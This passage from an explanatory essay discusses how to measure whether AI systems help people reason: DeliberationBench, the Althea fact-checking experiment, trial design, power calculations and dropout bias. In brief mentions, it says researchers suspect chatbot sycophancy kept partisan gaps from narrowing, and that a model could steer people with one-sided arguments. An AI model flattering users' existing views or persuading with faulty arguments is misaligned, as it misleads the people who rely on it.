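Decisions are harder to score than beliefs because their outcomes depend partly on luck. If a flood closes the baker's shop, that doesn't show that opening it was a mistake. One solution is to give people an invented case with known facts, such as a bakery that needs to sell 150 loaves a day but can bake only 60, and see whether they choose sensibly. For real plans, a developer can check whether the user acted on the objection, for example by testing the kitchen before signing a lease, and ask months later what the user wishes they had known.

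### When there is no right answer

Many political questions have no outcome against which to score people's answers. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes comparing an AI system's influence with that of a deliberative poll, a process people already consider fair. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens answer a survey, read balanced material, discuss it in small groups, question experts who disagree with each other, and then answer the survey again. If a conversation with a chatbot shifts opinion in roughly the same direction as the poll, that is some reassurance that its influence is fair. The comparison doesn't require anyone to decide which opinion is correct.

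Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six models. About three quarters discussed policy proposals, drawn from the 65 in four earlier polls, and the rest talked about travel. Around 44% of the people who discussed policy said the chat had changed their views. Across the proposals, their average shifts tended to go the same way as in the polls, while people who talked about travel showed no such pattern.

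But unlike the polls, the chats didn't bring people closer together. In the polls on American politics, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while after the chats it was essentially unchanged. Individual opinions also spread out slightly after the chats, though not clearly more than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suspect sycophancy but didn't test for it.

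The main comparison uses averages, which can hide growing disagreement. If ten supporters of a tax each move one point up and ten opponents each move one point down, the average stays the same even though the two sides have moved apart. Anyone using the benchmark should therefore look at the spread as well.

*AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, a plainer account by the same researchers, points out that a model could move people in the right direction with faulty or one-sided arguments. The researchers treat a correlation near or below zero as a warning, but they don't consider a perfect correlation the goal, and they advise against training models to match the polls. None of the six models was told to draw out counterarguments, so the results don't show how a questioning assistant would compare.

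### After the assistant has gone

If the aim is better reasoning, the user should reason better on a new question without the assistant. *Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few experiments to test this. Its 961 participants judged whether news claims were true. Some used an AI system that guided their reasoning, letting them choose how to investigate and asking for their own judgment as evidence came in. Others read a verdict written by the system, searched the web by themselves, or read unrelated news. Ten days later, the participants who returned judged new claims without the system.

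| | Right during the first session | Right about new claims ten days later |
|---|---|---|
| AI-guided reasoning | 83.5% | 58.7% |
| AI verdict | 84.0% | 60.8% |
| Own search | 73.2% | 77.1% |
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 61.4% |

Both AI versions helped a great deal while people were using them, but neither left people any better at judging new claims than reading unrelated news did. A developer who tested only during the first session would have reported a large success. The guided version resembles the questioning assistant in some ways, so the result is discouraging evidence about how much a single session can teach. Repeated practice might work better, but Churina and colleagues didn't test it.

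The good result for people who searched alone is less certain. The researchers recruited that group later instead of assigning people to it at random, and fewer than half of its members came back. Its members also practiced under the same conditions as the test, while the others practiced with a tool and took the test without it.

Churina and colleagues report that people who used the guided version kept up more of their checking habits than the others did. But they measured how much each habit changed after the session, not whether it grew or shrank. A follow-up should count something simpler, such as how many objections people write down without being asked.

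### Designing a trial

No published experiment compares all the options a developer could choose. In a suitable trial, people would first rate a mix of true and false claims, and the researchers would pick several that each person believes. Everyone would read the same short list of facts about those claims, so that no group had more information than another. The researchers would then randomly assign people to one of four groups.

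| Group | What people do next |
|---|---|
| Untreated | Talk to the assistant about travel |
| Written prompt | Write one or two reasons each belief might be wrong |
| Supplied counterarguments | Read the assistant's best honest case against each belief, and discuss it |
| Assistant-led self-critique | Answer the assistant's questions, which ask for reasons against each belief and respond to the answers |

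Comparing the written prompt with no treatment would show whether asking people to argue against themselves helps. Comparing assistant-led self-critique with the written prompt would show whether the assistant adds anything, and comparing it with supplied counterarguments would show whether asking people for counterarguments works better than giving them some, when everyone has the same facts. Trials of AI often leave out the written prompt, so they can't show whether the software or the exercise caused any improvement. *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (2026) includes a group that practices inquiry without AI for this reason.

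The main outcomes would be the Brier score and discernment, measured right after the task and again a month later. At the follow-up, people would also judge new claims without the assistant or a reminder to look for objections. The untreated group controls for regression to the mean, which would otherwise make any treatment seem to lower confidence.

The number of people needed in each group depends on *d*, the size of the effect the trial should be able to detect:

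*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no effect. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size if it exists. For *d* = 0.2, the formula gives about 390 people per group, or nearly 1,600 in all. Halving the effect to *d* = 0.1 quadruples the number of people, to about 1,570 per group, or nearly 6,300 in all. If the researchers apply a stricter threshold because they are making three main comparisons, they need about 520 people per group for *d* = 0.2 instead of 390.

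Effects this small are realistic. In Li's experiment, the chatbot's effects on empathy and understanding were about 0.15 compared with watching a video. The difference between two active treatments is likely to be smaller. A trial with 15 people per group, like the one with design students, can reliably detect only effects of about *d* = 1.0 or larger.

### Dropouts and people who skip the task

If 30% of people don't return for the follow-up, the trial has to start with 560 people per group to finish with 390. Recruiting extra people keeps the groups large enough, but it doesn't correct the bias if different kinds of people leave each group.

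Suppose self-critique has no effect. In each group of 100, half are flexible people whose confidence would drop by 10 points anyway, and half are stubborn people whose confidence wouldn't change, so the average drop is 5 points. If 20 of the stubborn people in the self-critique group find the questions annoying and quit, the average drop among the remaining 80 is 500 / 80 = 6.25 points, and self-critique seems to have worked.

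Researchers can reduce this problem by asking for a final rating even from people who abandon the conversation. They can also calculate how different the missing people would have to be to change the conclusion. In Churina's experiment, only 45.8% of those who searched alone came back, and they got 77.1% of the new claims right. If the rest would have averaged 48%, the whole group would have averaged 61.4%, the same as people who had only read unrelated news. The missing people would then have to be much worse at the task than people who had no practice, which is possible but unlikely. Churina and colleagues made a similar check and still found the advantage.

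Dropout was uneven in the number game too. Final confidence ratings were missing for 16.1% of the people who saw random examples but only 1.8% of those whose chatbot confirmed their guesses. Even if confidence had stayed the same for everyone missing from the random group, the average fall would have been about 48 points instead of 56.8, so dropout can't explain why confidence fell so far.

People who stay in the study but skip the task, like the 17.3% in Zhu's experiment, lower the average effect. At that rate, an effect of 0.2 among those who do the task becomes about 0.17 across the group, which takes about 570 people per group to detect. Excluding those who skip the task would be a mistake, because people willing to argue against their own views may differ from the rest to begin with.

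The main analysis should therefore keep everyone in the group they were assigned to. It then estimates the effect of asking users for counterarguments, including those who ignore the request, as many real users will. Researchers can also estimate the effect on people who did the task, using the same correction as for Zhu's experiment. But that correction assumes the request had no effect on people who didn't do it. This would be wrong if some of them thought of an objection but didn't type it, or found the question so irritating that they became surer of their view.
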